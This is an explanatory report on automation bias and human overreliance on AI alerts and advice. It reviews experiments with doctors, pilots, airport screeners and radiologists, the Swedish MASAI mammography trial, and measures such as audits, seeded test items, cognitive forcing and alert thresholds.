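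A machine trained on reviewers' past decisions is likely to make the same mistakes they did. If a bank's analysts have always dismissed a certain kind of fraud, their records will list those payments as genuine, and software trained on the records will learn not to flag them. Because its alerts match their own judgement, the analysts will have no reason to check the payments it doesn't flag.

Lu and Yin also tested whether people still judge a model by how often it agrees with them once they know its overall accuracy. In their second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. From then on, accuracy affected how much they relied on the model, and agreement had no significant effect of its own. Among people who learned that their model was 80% accurate, those who had disagreed with it more often seemed to rely on it more,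 though the difference was not significant. They may have concluded that their own answers had been wrong.

The third experiment, which again gave no feedback, varied how confident people were in the cases where they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreement on a case they felt sure about reduced their reliance if they had also felt sure about the cases where they and the model agreed, but made no detectable difference if they had mostly agreed on cases they were unsure about. New reviewers, who feel unsure about most cases, may therefore keep relying on a machine even when it contradicts something they do know. However, the participants were lay people predicting romance for small bonuses, and experienced reviewers may respond differently.

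### Forty heart sounds and a failing AI

An accuracy figure helps only while it remains true. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people with medical training would notice when an AI's stated accuracy no longer held. Each of the 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI that the instructions said had been 96% accurate in testing. They could replay each recording as often as they wanted and see it as a graph.

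The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right on 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. In the last block, the researchers also paired each recording with the graph of a different one, as an extra sign that something had broken. The published procedure does not mention telling participants whether their answers were right.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have done better by copying the AI. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people did before seeing its recommendation. They overrode some of its mistakes, but not enough to make up for the harm it did.

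When asked afterwards about their experience, only six of the 48 (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) reported a decline. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

The decline should have been visible in how often the AI disagreed with the doctors. A doctor who is right about 75% of the sounds unaided would typically agree with the AI on about seven of the ten sounds in the first block but only two or three in the last. No single disagreement gave her much reason to suspect the AI, because if it really was 96% accurate, it was eight times as likely as she was to be right whenever they disagreed. The number of disagreements was the only sign, since a 96% accurate AI would disagree with her on seven or more sounds out of ten less than 1% of the time. To notice this, she would have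 had to keep count and trust her own judgment.

Participants seem to have doubted themselves instead. In the group that classified each sound before seeing the recommendation, confidence in those first answers fell over the four blocks, although the answers did not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that confidence fell faster than trust in the AI, but the evidence is thin, because both fell by about a third of a point over the whole experiment.

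Judging first, a form of cognitive forcing, did not help people catch the AI's errors, although the researchers had predicted it would. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The effect of judging first varied significantly across the four blocks, but with 24 people per group, a simple comparison of the last block alone is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.09). The experiment is therefore better evidence that judging first failed to help than that it did harm. The first judgements also gave the researchers an unaided score for comparison, which a hospital could use to spot a failing machine.

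Several features of the experiment limit how far the results apply. The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 18 of the 48 were final-year medical students, and only 11 were experienced physicians. Accounting for experience did not change the results. All participants went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or boredom could have contributed to the decline. However, the accuracy of their first answers stayed steady, which counts against that explanation and against the idea that the mismatched graphs confused them. A real malfunction would probably be milder and harder to notice than an AI that is wrong every time.

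This experiment gave no group feedback, so it can't show that feedback would have exposed the failure. The results from Jones and colleagues suggest that giving participants the correct answers immediately would have helped. Hospitals can rarely do this, and doctors usually see only whether the patient got better.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Seeing outcomes does not always prevent overreliance. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited doctors online and asked them to decide whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the doctors immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the chance of recovery was the same in both groups.

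In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The drug worked equally well for everyone, but the doctors gave it to 89% of patients with the "high" label and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for patients with the label and 51 for the rest.

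In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of patients labeled "high" and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating was zero for both.

The doctors' own choices made the labels look right. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 patients with the "high" label would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, because more of the "high" group got a drug that worked. In the second experiment, the two groups recovered equally often, but a doctor who remembered only patients who took the drug and got better would recall about 16 with the "high" label and eight without it. To test the labels, a doctor had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but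 a doctor who treated nearly everyone with the "high" label had hardly any untreated patients in that group.

Vinas and colleagues conclude that doctors struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI. This conclusion is more convincing for the drug than for the labels. In the first experiment, a typical doctor treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. The gap between two recovery rates then has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so she couldn't have ruled out a difference as large as the one she reported. Continuing to give the labels some weight was defensible, especially as nothing in the instructions suggested that the AI was unreliable. The second experiment gave doctors much stronger evidence that the drug was useless. A typical doctor saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients recover at the same rate, yet rated the drug as moderately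 effective or better.

Part of that error may come from how doctors understood the question. Some may have reported the share of treated patients who recovered instead of the difference the drug made. That share was 70%, and doctors' ratings for patients with the "high" label were close to 70 in both experiments.

The experiments also can't show that the doctors were deferring to a machine in particular, because no group received the same labels from a human expert. In an earlier study by the same researchers, members of the public responded in much the same way to labels that were not described as coming from an AI. The doctors also had no medical history or other information, so the label was their only guide at the start.

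In the conversations with GPT-4.5, feedback showed directly whether the advice had been right. Here, each recovery was only weak evidence about the labels, and the doctors had to combine 60 of them from memory. A simple count of recoveries by label and treatment would have shown that the drug was useless. A reviewer who sees outcomes one by one may be in the same position, even if the institution's records are enough to show that the machine is wrong.

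### How many unflagged items must an audit check?

To learn how many problems the machine misses, someone has to check unflagged items, and in the first section's queue only 50 of the 94,575 are real problems. If auditors check n items at random, the chance that they find at least one problem is about

1 − (1 − 50 ÷ 94,575)ⁿ

An audit of 1,000 items has a 41% chance of finding at least one problem, so more often than not it will find nothing. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 5,700 items, or about 5,500 if they all come from a single week's queue, because auditors never draw the same item twice. At 53 seconds each, checking 5,700 items takes 84 hours, which is more than the two reviewers together work in a week.

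An audit that finds nothing is also easy to misread. If auditors check 1,000 items and find no problems, the true rate of missed problems could still be as high as 0.3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, the machine would miss about 280 problems a week instead of 50, and catch only 61% of real problems instead of 90%. A manager who took the audit as proof that the machine misses almost nothing would be treating a lack of reported errors as evidence of accuracy, as a reviewer might.

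Finding one problem shows that the machine misses some, but not how many. To find ten on average, auditors would have to check about 19,000 items, and chance alone would typically put their estimate off by about 30%. These figures also assume that auditors recognise every problem they see, which the low-prevalence effect makes unlikely. If they overlook 30% of problems, they would have to check about 8,100 items instead of 5,700 for a 95% chance of finding one.

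Mistakes are much easier to find among dismissed alerts than among unflagged items. The reviewer who dismissed 880 of 1,000 alerts missed 23 real problems, so 2.6% of her dismissals were mistakes, about 49 times the rate among unflagged items. Checking 100 of her dismissals at random gives a 94% chance of finding at least one mistake. An institution with little time for audits will therefore learn more per hour by starting with dismissed alerts, though it will learn only about its reviewers' mistakes, not about problems the machine failed to flag.

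If the machine scores every item, auditors can improve their chances of finding missed problems by sampling most heavily just below the alert threshold, where such problems are probably most common. They still need to sample some of the lowest-scoring items, because the machine may give a very low score to a new kind of problem. Seeded test items take far less effort, but they measure how well reviewers handle planted problems, not how many real ones the machine has missed.

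## What reduces overreliance?

In experiments, people followed fewer wrong alerts after a briefing about automation bias, and when they had to think before seeing the machine's advice. Neither measure eliminated the errors, and most measures do nothing about problems the machine failed to flag. Institutions can also plant test items in the queue, add a second reviewer or send fewer alerts, but there is less direct evidence on how these changes affect overreliance.

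### Training

In the follow-up to Skitka's cockpit experiment, 144 students flew alone or in pairs, and the study compared three briefings. The first told students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and the second told them that they must. The third also required checking, and it explained omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, for instance by watching the gauges while the aid was silent.

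| Briefing | Wrong instructions followed (of six) |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 (64%) |
| You must check | 3.31 (55%) |
| You must check, plus an explanation of the bias | 2.59 (43%) |

The full briefing cut commission errors by about a third compared with the usual one, and it took little extra effort because it was part of the spoken instructions before a five-minute practice session. Skitka reports that it did significantly better than the order to check by itself. But that difference is uncertain, at 0.72 errors with a standard error of about 0.5 if the groups were equal in size, so the explanation may have added little to the order.

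No briefing changed the number of omission errors, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported when they published the experiment in 2000. This is probably because people get no cue when the system misses an event, so they would have to keep watching the gauges while steering. A wrong instruction at least gives them something to check at a particular moment. But a cue may not be enough, since half the students saw "Verify" beside every instruction and it made no significant difference to their errors.

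The students flew straight after the briefing, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. Longer courses don't guarantee protection. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse when the advice contained planted errors.

People may learn more from seeing a machine fail than from being told that it can. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers measured how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis people looked at, which is a more direct measure of complacency than counting errors. People who had seen the aid fail checked more, but still not always enough. The people who followed wrong diagnoses were among those who checked least, but many people who checked too little made no such error.

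The experiment had 24 participants, too few to usefully estimate how many commission errors this training prevents. Trainers also have to decide how often the aid should fail during training. If trainees see five failures in an hour and the real system fails once a month, they may check far too much at first, then stop checking when they find no failures.

### Shared responsibility and accountability

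Two-person crews did no better than students working alone. Students missed about 31% of the events that the aid did not announce. If two people had watched independently and each missed 31%, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time.

The pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped with monitoring and worked through 75 multiplication problems, so the crews were not really two independent observers. People may also try less hard when they share a job, which psychologists call *social loafing*. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in three-person groups made more than twice as many errors on a vigilance task as people working alone.

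Accountability might reduce overreliance, because people who expect to answer for a decision have more reason to check it. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, trying to make some pilots feel more accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards. Careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable, so the feeling itself may not have caused the extra checking or the lower error rate.

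In a separate experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer omission errors as well as fewer commission errors, which the briefings had not achieved. Professional pilots are already accountable for their flying, so accountability imposed by an experimenter may have little further effect on them.

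To get the students' result, a workplace would have to hold reviewers accountable for accuracy, including problems they missed. Many workplaces can't, because they don't know how the cases turned out. Asking reviewers to explain their decisions is a poor substitute. When the pilots in the 1998 study described how they had decided, they tended to "remember" cues that one would expect but that had not been there. A reviewer could likewise honestly report having seen evidence for an alert when she had not.

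### Making people think before they see the advice

Cognitive forcing is meant to change the decision rather than the person's attitude. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), online participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. The analysis covered 199 people. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

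Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some of these participants also saw a note when the AI's confidence was low. Others had one of three forcing designs, which made them click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

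| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy didn't change because, as Vasconcelos and colleagues note, forcing also makes people rely less on correct advice. Judging from the averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right and rose from 8% to 27% when it was wrong. At those rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time.

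Most alert queues exceed that error rate, since their precision is often far below 79%. But the calculation applies only if reviewers tend to accept the machine's suggestions. Where they already reject nearly every alert, their main error is dismissing true ones, and making them more sceptical would not help.

The forcing designs also take time. A 30-second wait on all 5,425 alerts in the first section's queue would use 45 of the two reviewers' 80 hours a week. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using these designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision, but the system would have to predict which cases those are.

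Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The researchers also worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people's rate of complete answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) rose from 2% to 11%, while the others showed no significant gain. But the two groups gained almost equally in finding the right ingredient (21 and 17 percentage points), so the evidence for unequal benefits depends on the measure used.

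Later experiments have been less encouraging. Schlicker and colleagues tested doctors and medical students with a failing AI, and judging first did not help them. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people judged whether faces matched, and delaying the AI's advice in several ways did not significantly improve their overall performance compared with showing it immediately.

In the face-matching experiment, people were more likely to follow advice they had asked for, whether or not it was correct. Presumably they asked when they were unsure, which is when they were least able to spot a mistake. When they didn't ask, they avoided more of the AI's errors but missed the benefit of its correct answers.

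Changing the wording of the advice may work better than delaying it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the same system only flagged something about the case without recommending an action.

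This change requires almost no resources, but it has the same weakness as forcing. A flag that doesn't change people's decisions protects them from a bad machine's errors, but it may also keep them from benefiting from a good machine. In that experiment, people had no bias for the machine to correct, so they lost little by ignoring it.

### A traffic light for physicians

Forcing and neutral wording reduce the influence of all advice. A better measure would make people more suspicious only of advice that is likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who ran the earlier trial of physicians in Pakistan, tested such a measure in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

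In one randomized trial, 72 physicians each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a language model. In three cases, the recommendations contained deliberate and clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw two *nudges*, prompts that steer people without restricting what they can do. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests. The second was a rating of the recommendation for the case at hand, averaged from three language models of different families and shown as a number and a red, amber or green light.

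Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored diagnostic reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher in the group with the nudges (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, planted errors in half the cases had lowered scores by about 14 points, so the nudges might recover roughly half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and physicians.

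The light probably helps more by giving physicians information than by changing how they think. It is a second opinion on the advice, so a physician who simply obeyed it could improve without thinking any harder. She would then make a new kind of mistake whenever the three models were all wrong. The researchers planted the errors themselves, which may have made them unusually easy for the models to catch. Models may share more of the mistakes they make on their own.

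The 7.6 points are also an average across all six cases, so they don't show how much came from physicians rejecting wrong advice and how much from their making better use of correct advice. Because the treatment group saw both nudges, the trial can't show whether the accuracy figure contributed anything. Schlicker and colleagues suspected that a stated accuracy of 96% had made their participants trust a failing AI too much.

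The participants were also a select group, since the trial's registry entry, *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, required at least ten hours of structured training on language models. Busy physicians who lack that training and encounter the light hundreds of times might come to ignore it or obey it automatically.

Nudges that succeed in a small test can fail in routine use. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes six prompts built into electronic health records, such as a list with recommended drugs at the top. In a pilot at two clinics, doctors followed a diabetes guideline for older patients about five percentage points more often, but the full randomised trial found no effect.

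### Seeded test items in airport X-ray screening

Seeded test items measure how well an institution's reviewers are doing, which training and nudges do not. Many airports use *Threat Image Projection*, which inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a planted image. If it was, the screener checks the X-ray again with the planted image removed. If not, staff search the bag.

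The method measures how many threats each screener finds, gives screeners prompt feedback, which they almost never get from real threats, and makes threats less rare, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) tested the first of these with four years of records from a European airport, covering 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. It compared them with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of those items. A screener whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had 46% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance of passing to about 85%.

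The planted images therefore distinguish better screeners from worse ones, but only if each screener sees many of them. Buser and colleagues calculated how many images a screener must see before 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people rather than chance. They found that it took 93 in the first half-year and 189 in the last. For 80%, the usual minimum when a score has consequences for the person, it took 159 and 324. Screeners saw an average of 345 in half a year. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger also recommended pooling results over time and using a large, representative collection of images.

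More images became necessary because the average hit rate rose above 90%, which made it hard to tell good screeners apart. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the planted items, but Buser and colleagues could not determine which. Screeners had some opportunity to learn the items, which were shown from four angles in two collections, with about 1,000 images in each. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year. A screener who saw the average number of images for four years would have seen each item roughly four or five times, although in different bags and positions.

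Screeners can also recognise a planted image because it looks fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images may undermine the method. In earlier research by the same group, screeners at an international airport judged about a third of the images unrealistic. Hit rates on planted images were also higher than in the covert tests, so a screener who finds 90% of planted images will not necessarily find 90% of real weapons.

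It is less clear whether planted images make screeners better at finding real threats, because Buser and colleagues had no comparison group working without them. In the laboratory, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised both detection and false alarms. Planted images may also do some harm. If a screener reports a threat and learns that it is not a planted image, she may assume that the bag is safe, because every threat she found before was planted.

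The airport system recorded only hits and misses, not false alarms, so a screener who reported every bag would score 100%. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which gives screeners a reason to report more bags whether or not they get better at detecting threats. An institution that copies the method should plant harmless items as well as real problems.

The airport's X-ray machines also had no automatic explosive detection, so the results concern unaided search rather than overreliance on alerts. Maguire and Dunn evaluated the method for the US Federal Aviation Administration on a scanner that does detect explosives automatically, a setting closer to alert review.

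Adding test items to a queue of alerts takes little time. The airport aimed to plant images in 2.9% of bags. At the same rate, 5,425 weekly alerts would need 157 test items, which would take the two reviewers about 2.3 hours. In less than two weeks, each reviewer would see 125 items, the average number that screeners needed for the 70% standard. If half the test items were harmless, measuring a reviewer's hit rate would take twice as long. The estimate assumes that reviewers differ in skill about as much as screeners do.

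### Independent second review

The cockpit crews shared one screen and one set of buttons. A second reviewer who judges each case without seeing the first decision should do better, because she can't leave the work to her colleague. But she won't catch a mistake that she also makes, and both reviewers may well accept the same persuasive wrong alert.

The reviewer in the earlier example dismisses 880 of 1,000 alerts, including 23 real frauds. If a colleague of equal skill reviewed those 880 independently, and the bank blocked a payment when either of them confirmed the alert, the colleague would catch about 17 of the 23 missed frauds, but the bank would block about 56 more genuine payments. At $200 for a missed fraud and $10 for a blocked genuine payment, the cost of mistakes would fall from $5,200 to about $2,440.

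The colleague needs 13 hours for this at 53 seconds per alert. She would need about 70 hours for the whole weekly queue, which would nearly double the staff. A cheaper option is for the first reviewer to confirm more doubtful alerts, which would cut the cost of her mistakes to $3,540, as the section on measurement showed. Second review would save $1,100 more than that, so it is worth the money only if the colleague's time costs less than about $85 an hour. The saving is smaller if the two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

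The bank should also choose which decisions to review again based on the error it wants to prevent. Reviewing dismissed alerts finds missed frauds. To undo commission errors, the colleague would have to review the 120 confirmed alerts instead, which takes less than two hours.

### Sending fewer alerts

An institution can also give reviewers more time for each alert by raising the score at which the machine flags an item. Suppose it raises this threshold so that the machine flags 81% of real problems instead of 90%, and 2% of harmless items instead of 5%. These rates are assumed, but they are roughly what a higher threshold would produce if d′ stayed the same. As before, the two reviewers have 80 hours a week, a proper check takes five minutes, and a decision without a proper check takes ten seconds.

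| | Current threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per week | 5,425 | 2,395 |
| Real problems among the alerts | 450 | 405 |
| Real problems not flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| Time per alert | 53 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Alerts properly checked | 806 (15%) | 910 (38%) |

The change removes 3,030 alerts and gives reviewers another 67 seconds for each remaining alert, but they never see 45 real problems that the machine used to flag.

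The number of proper checks hardly rises, because reviewers were spending only ten seconds each on most of the alerts that disappear. But those checks now cover alerts that are twice as likely to be real. If reviewers chose at random which alerts to check, they would properly check 154 real problems a week instead of 67.

Whether this makes up for the 45 lost problems depends on what happens to the alerts that nobody checks. If reviewers dismiss them all, the higher threshold more than doubles the number of problems caught, from 67 to 154. If a ten-second look catches 90% of the real ones, the higher threshold lowers the number from about 412 to 380. The two thresholds catch the same number when quick decisions catch about two-thirds of the real problems. A bank could measure that share with seeded test items before changing its threshold.

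Removing a whole type of alert can eliminate more alerts per missed problem than raising the threshold for all of them. Suppose one rule produces 2,000 of the 5,425 alerts but catches only ten real problems. Switching it off eliminates 200 alerts for each problem missed, compared with 67 for the higher threshold. However, the ten missed problems are all of one kind, and if a fraudster discovers that nobody watches for that kind, the number missed may grow.

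Repeated alerts are the safest to remove. Clinicians at the New York clinics almost never accepted a drug alert they had already overridden, so hiding the repeats would lose only about one acceptance in 1,000. The software should still show the alert again if the dose or the patient's condition changes, because the first decision may no longer be right.

### Problems the machine did not flag

Raising the threshold nearly doubles the number of unflagged problems, from 50 to 95. Most of the other measures do not change that number. The physicians' traffic light rates advice the machine has already given, and a colleague who reviews alerts sees no more of the unflagged items than the first reviewer did. The briefing about automation bias covered omission errors but did not reduce them.

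Lowering the threshold reduces these omissions. If the same machine flagged 10% of harmless items, it would catch about 95% of real problems and leave 25 unflagged instead of 50. But it would also raise 10,425 alerts a week, leaving reviewers 28 seconds for each.

Where reviewers see every item, as in breast screening, it could help to have them search each image before the machine's marks appear, a form of cognitive forcing. They then couldn't cut the first search short because a mark was absent. The NHS readers, who overlooked more cancers when the AI had missed them, would have recorded their own findings before seeing its output. Reviewers could still abandon a correct finding afterwards, and reading every image in two stages takes longer.

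Airport screeners inspect every bag, so planted images measure their misses directly. If reviewers see only alerts, the institution would first have to give them some unflagged items to read. Reading a thousand a week at 53 seconds each would take about 15 hours, nearly a fifth of the two reviewers' time. If 3% of those items contained planted problems, each reviewer would see 15 a week and need about eight weeks to reach the 125 that give a usable score.

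## Which findings carry over to screening done by AI?

Much of the older research carries over to AI screening when reviewers can still see the evidence and have to find rare problems in it. Breast screening is the clearest case. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. The older research applies less well when an AI writes out its reasons, when its mistakes change over time, or when no decision is clearly right.

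### How the tasks compare

The work of pilots, pharmacists and baggage screeners differs in several ways from reviewing an AI system's output. The table describes typical cases, and individual systems vary.

| Task | Real problems | Cost of a check | Evidence visible? | Machine's errors | Written reasons? | Does the truth arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit warnings | Very rare | Seconds | Yes | Mostly stable | No | Usually, and soon |
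| Drug alerts | Uncommon | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Stable until someone edits the rules | Brief | Seldom |
| Baggage X-rays | Very rare | Minutes, for a bag search | Yes | Change with new threats | No | Only for searched bags |
| Text | Varies by queue | Seconds, or longer if context matters | Text yes, context often no | Cluster by topic and dialect | Often | Sometimes, after an appeal |
| Code | Varies by project | Minutes to hours | Yes, but there is a lot of it | Cluster by type of flaw | Often | When a flaw causes trouble |
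| Faces | Rare in large searches | Seconds to look, but hard to decide | Yes | Cluster by image quality and group | Rarely | Sometimes, after an investigation |
| Transactions | Rare | Minutes, or a call to the customer | Partly | Drift as fraudsters adapt | Sometimes | Often weeks later |

Real problems are rare in most of these queues, whether or not AI does the screening, so the effects of low prevalence should appear in both. The time needed to verify an alert differs more. A pilot can verify a warning by glancing at a gauge, but a programmer may need an hour to confirm that a program never checks the length of an input, because the check could be in any of several files. If people follow wrong advice mainly because they don't look for other evidence, as Skitka concluded, overreliance should be worse with code than with gauges.

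An AI system's errors are also harder for reviewers to learn. The rules behind a drug alert stay the same until someone edits them, so a pharmacist can learn that a particular warning is usually pointless. An AI system's errors depend on training data that reviewers can't see, and a software update can suddenly change them.

Clustered errors are easy to overlook in an average. Suppose an AI system misjudges 50 of 1,000 posts, and 20 of those errors are among the 50 posts written in one dialect. The system is 95% accurate overall but wrong about 40% of the posts in that dialect. A reviewer who rechecks 50 posts at random will find two or three errors on average, while one who rechecks the 50 posts in the dialect will find 20. Clustered errors are therefore easier to catch than scattered ones if the reviewer knows where they are.

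### The Swedish mammography trial

Researchers in the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers and standard screening detected 73.8%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

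The counts behind these percentages come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
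| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and hardly any more healthy women had to return for tests.

The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret because most of the extra cancers found with AI would probably not have surfaced within two years. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 (80%) with AI and 262 out of 355 (74%) without. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 76 more found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. If both groups had had 355 cancers and the AI group had missed 82, its sensitivity would have been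 77%.

Finding a cancer years early can save a life, but it can also lead to treatment for a cancer that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade, non-invasive cancers, which would have added most clearly to overtreatment. The trial shows that AI support was not much worse at preventing interval cancers and may have been better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

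### What the Swedish workflow supplied

The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. A radiologist read each examination, including those with the lowest scores, and a second radiologist also read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a procedure in which the software could mark suspicious spots only on examinations with risk scores of 8 to 10, about 30% of the total. This restriction was meant to limit distraction and false positives. Radiologists read each image without the marks first and then switched them on. This is a form of cognitive forcing, but a mild one because the radiologists had already seen the risk score. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and they could refer a difficult case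 to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

The score served as a graded alert. Hernström and colleagues wanted it to influence the radiologists, and they call this influence a "beneficial bias". If radiologists know that cancer is common among high-risk images and very rare among the rest, they should miss fewer cancers in the first group and recall fewer healthy women from the second.

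A rough calculation supports the idea. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If 88% of the trial's 338 detected cancers had that score, about 7.8% of the high-risk examinations contained a detected cancer, compared with 0.08% of the others. This is close to the 8.3% and 0.05% in the first section's queue. A radiologist who demands the same evidence in both groups would ignore a nearly hundredfold difference in how common cancer is.

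Radiologists often overrode the software's strongest alerts. The software flagged 655 examinations as extra high risk, and the researchers had told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false positive. The radiologists recalled 38.9% of them, overriding about 400 alerts.

The follow-up shows that most of these overrides were right. Even if all 82 interval cancers in the AI group had been among the 400 women, about four in five of the overrides would still have been correct by that standard. Few institutions can check overrides this way. The researchers used pathology reports to identify cancers among the recalled women, and they followed the other women for two years to find cancers that screening had missed. They followed up unflagged cases as well as flagged ones, which a bank or a security team would find very hard to do.

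The radiologists also got feedback from the results for recalled women. AI support raised the detection rate by 20% among the first 80,000 women and by 29% overall, which implies a gain of about 57% among the remaining 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the AI and trusted it more as they received this feedback. The principal investigator was the only radiologist who knew the interim results, so news of the AI's success can't explain the change. However, the difference between 20% and 57% could be due to chance.

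### Does the success mean that radiologists did not rely too much on the AI?

Reviewers can rely too much on an aid even when it improves their overall results. Students in Skitka's simulated cockpit also scored higher with their aid, although they missed many of the events it failed to announce. In the Swedish trial, some radiologists may have overlooked cancers that the AI had given low scores, but found more than enough others through its correct alerts to make up for those misses. Ten NHS readers overlooked more cancers when the AI had missed them. That result is compatible with the Swedish one because the researchers in the NHS study had chosen cases with many AI errors.

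The trial also can't show which part of the workflow mattered, because researchers compared the whole workflow with standard reading and did not test versions without the first look or the second reader. They used one version of the software and one manufacturer's mammography machines throughout, so the radiologists never had to notice a change in the AI's errors.

Other mammography studies found smaller gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a Korean study in which AI support raised detection by 13.8% and a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which replacing one of two radiologists with AI raised it by only 4%. The review pooled these two studies with MASAI and estimated a 13% gain (95% confidence interval from a 17% loss to a 55% gain), but it advises against using this figure because the studies addressed different questions.

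*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD could not see the AI's results during their first reading, and that the examinations the AI rated highest-risk went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything. This design keeps the AI from influencing the first reading, but it also keeps the AI's marks from helping a radiologist who has overlooked something. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the larger gain in MASAI may come partly from giving radiologists the AI's information while they read, or from the different software.

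### Alerts that appear only after a decision

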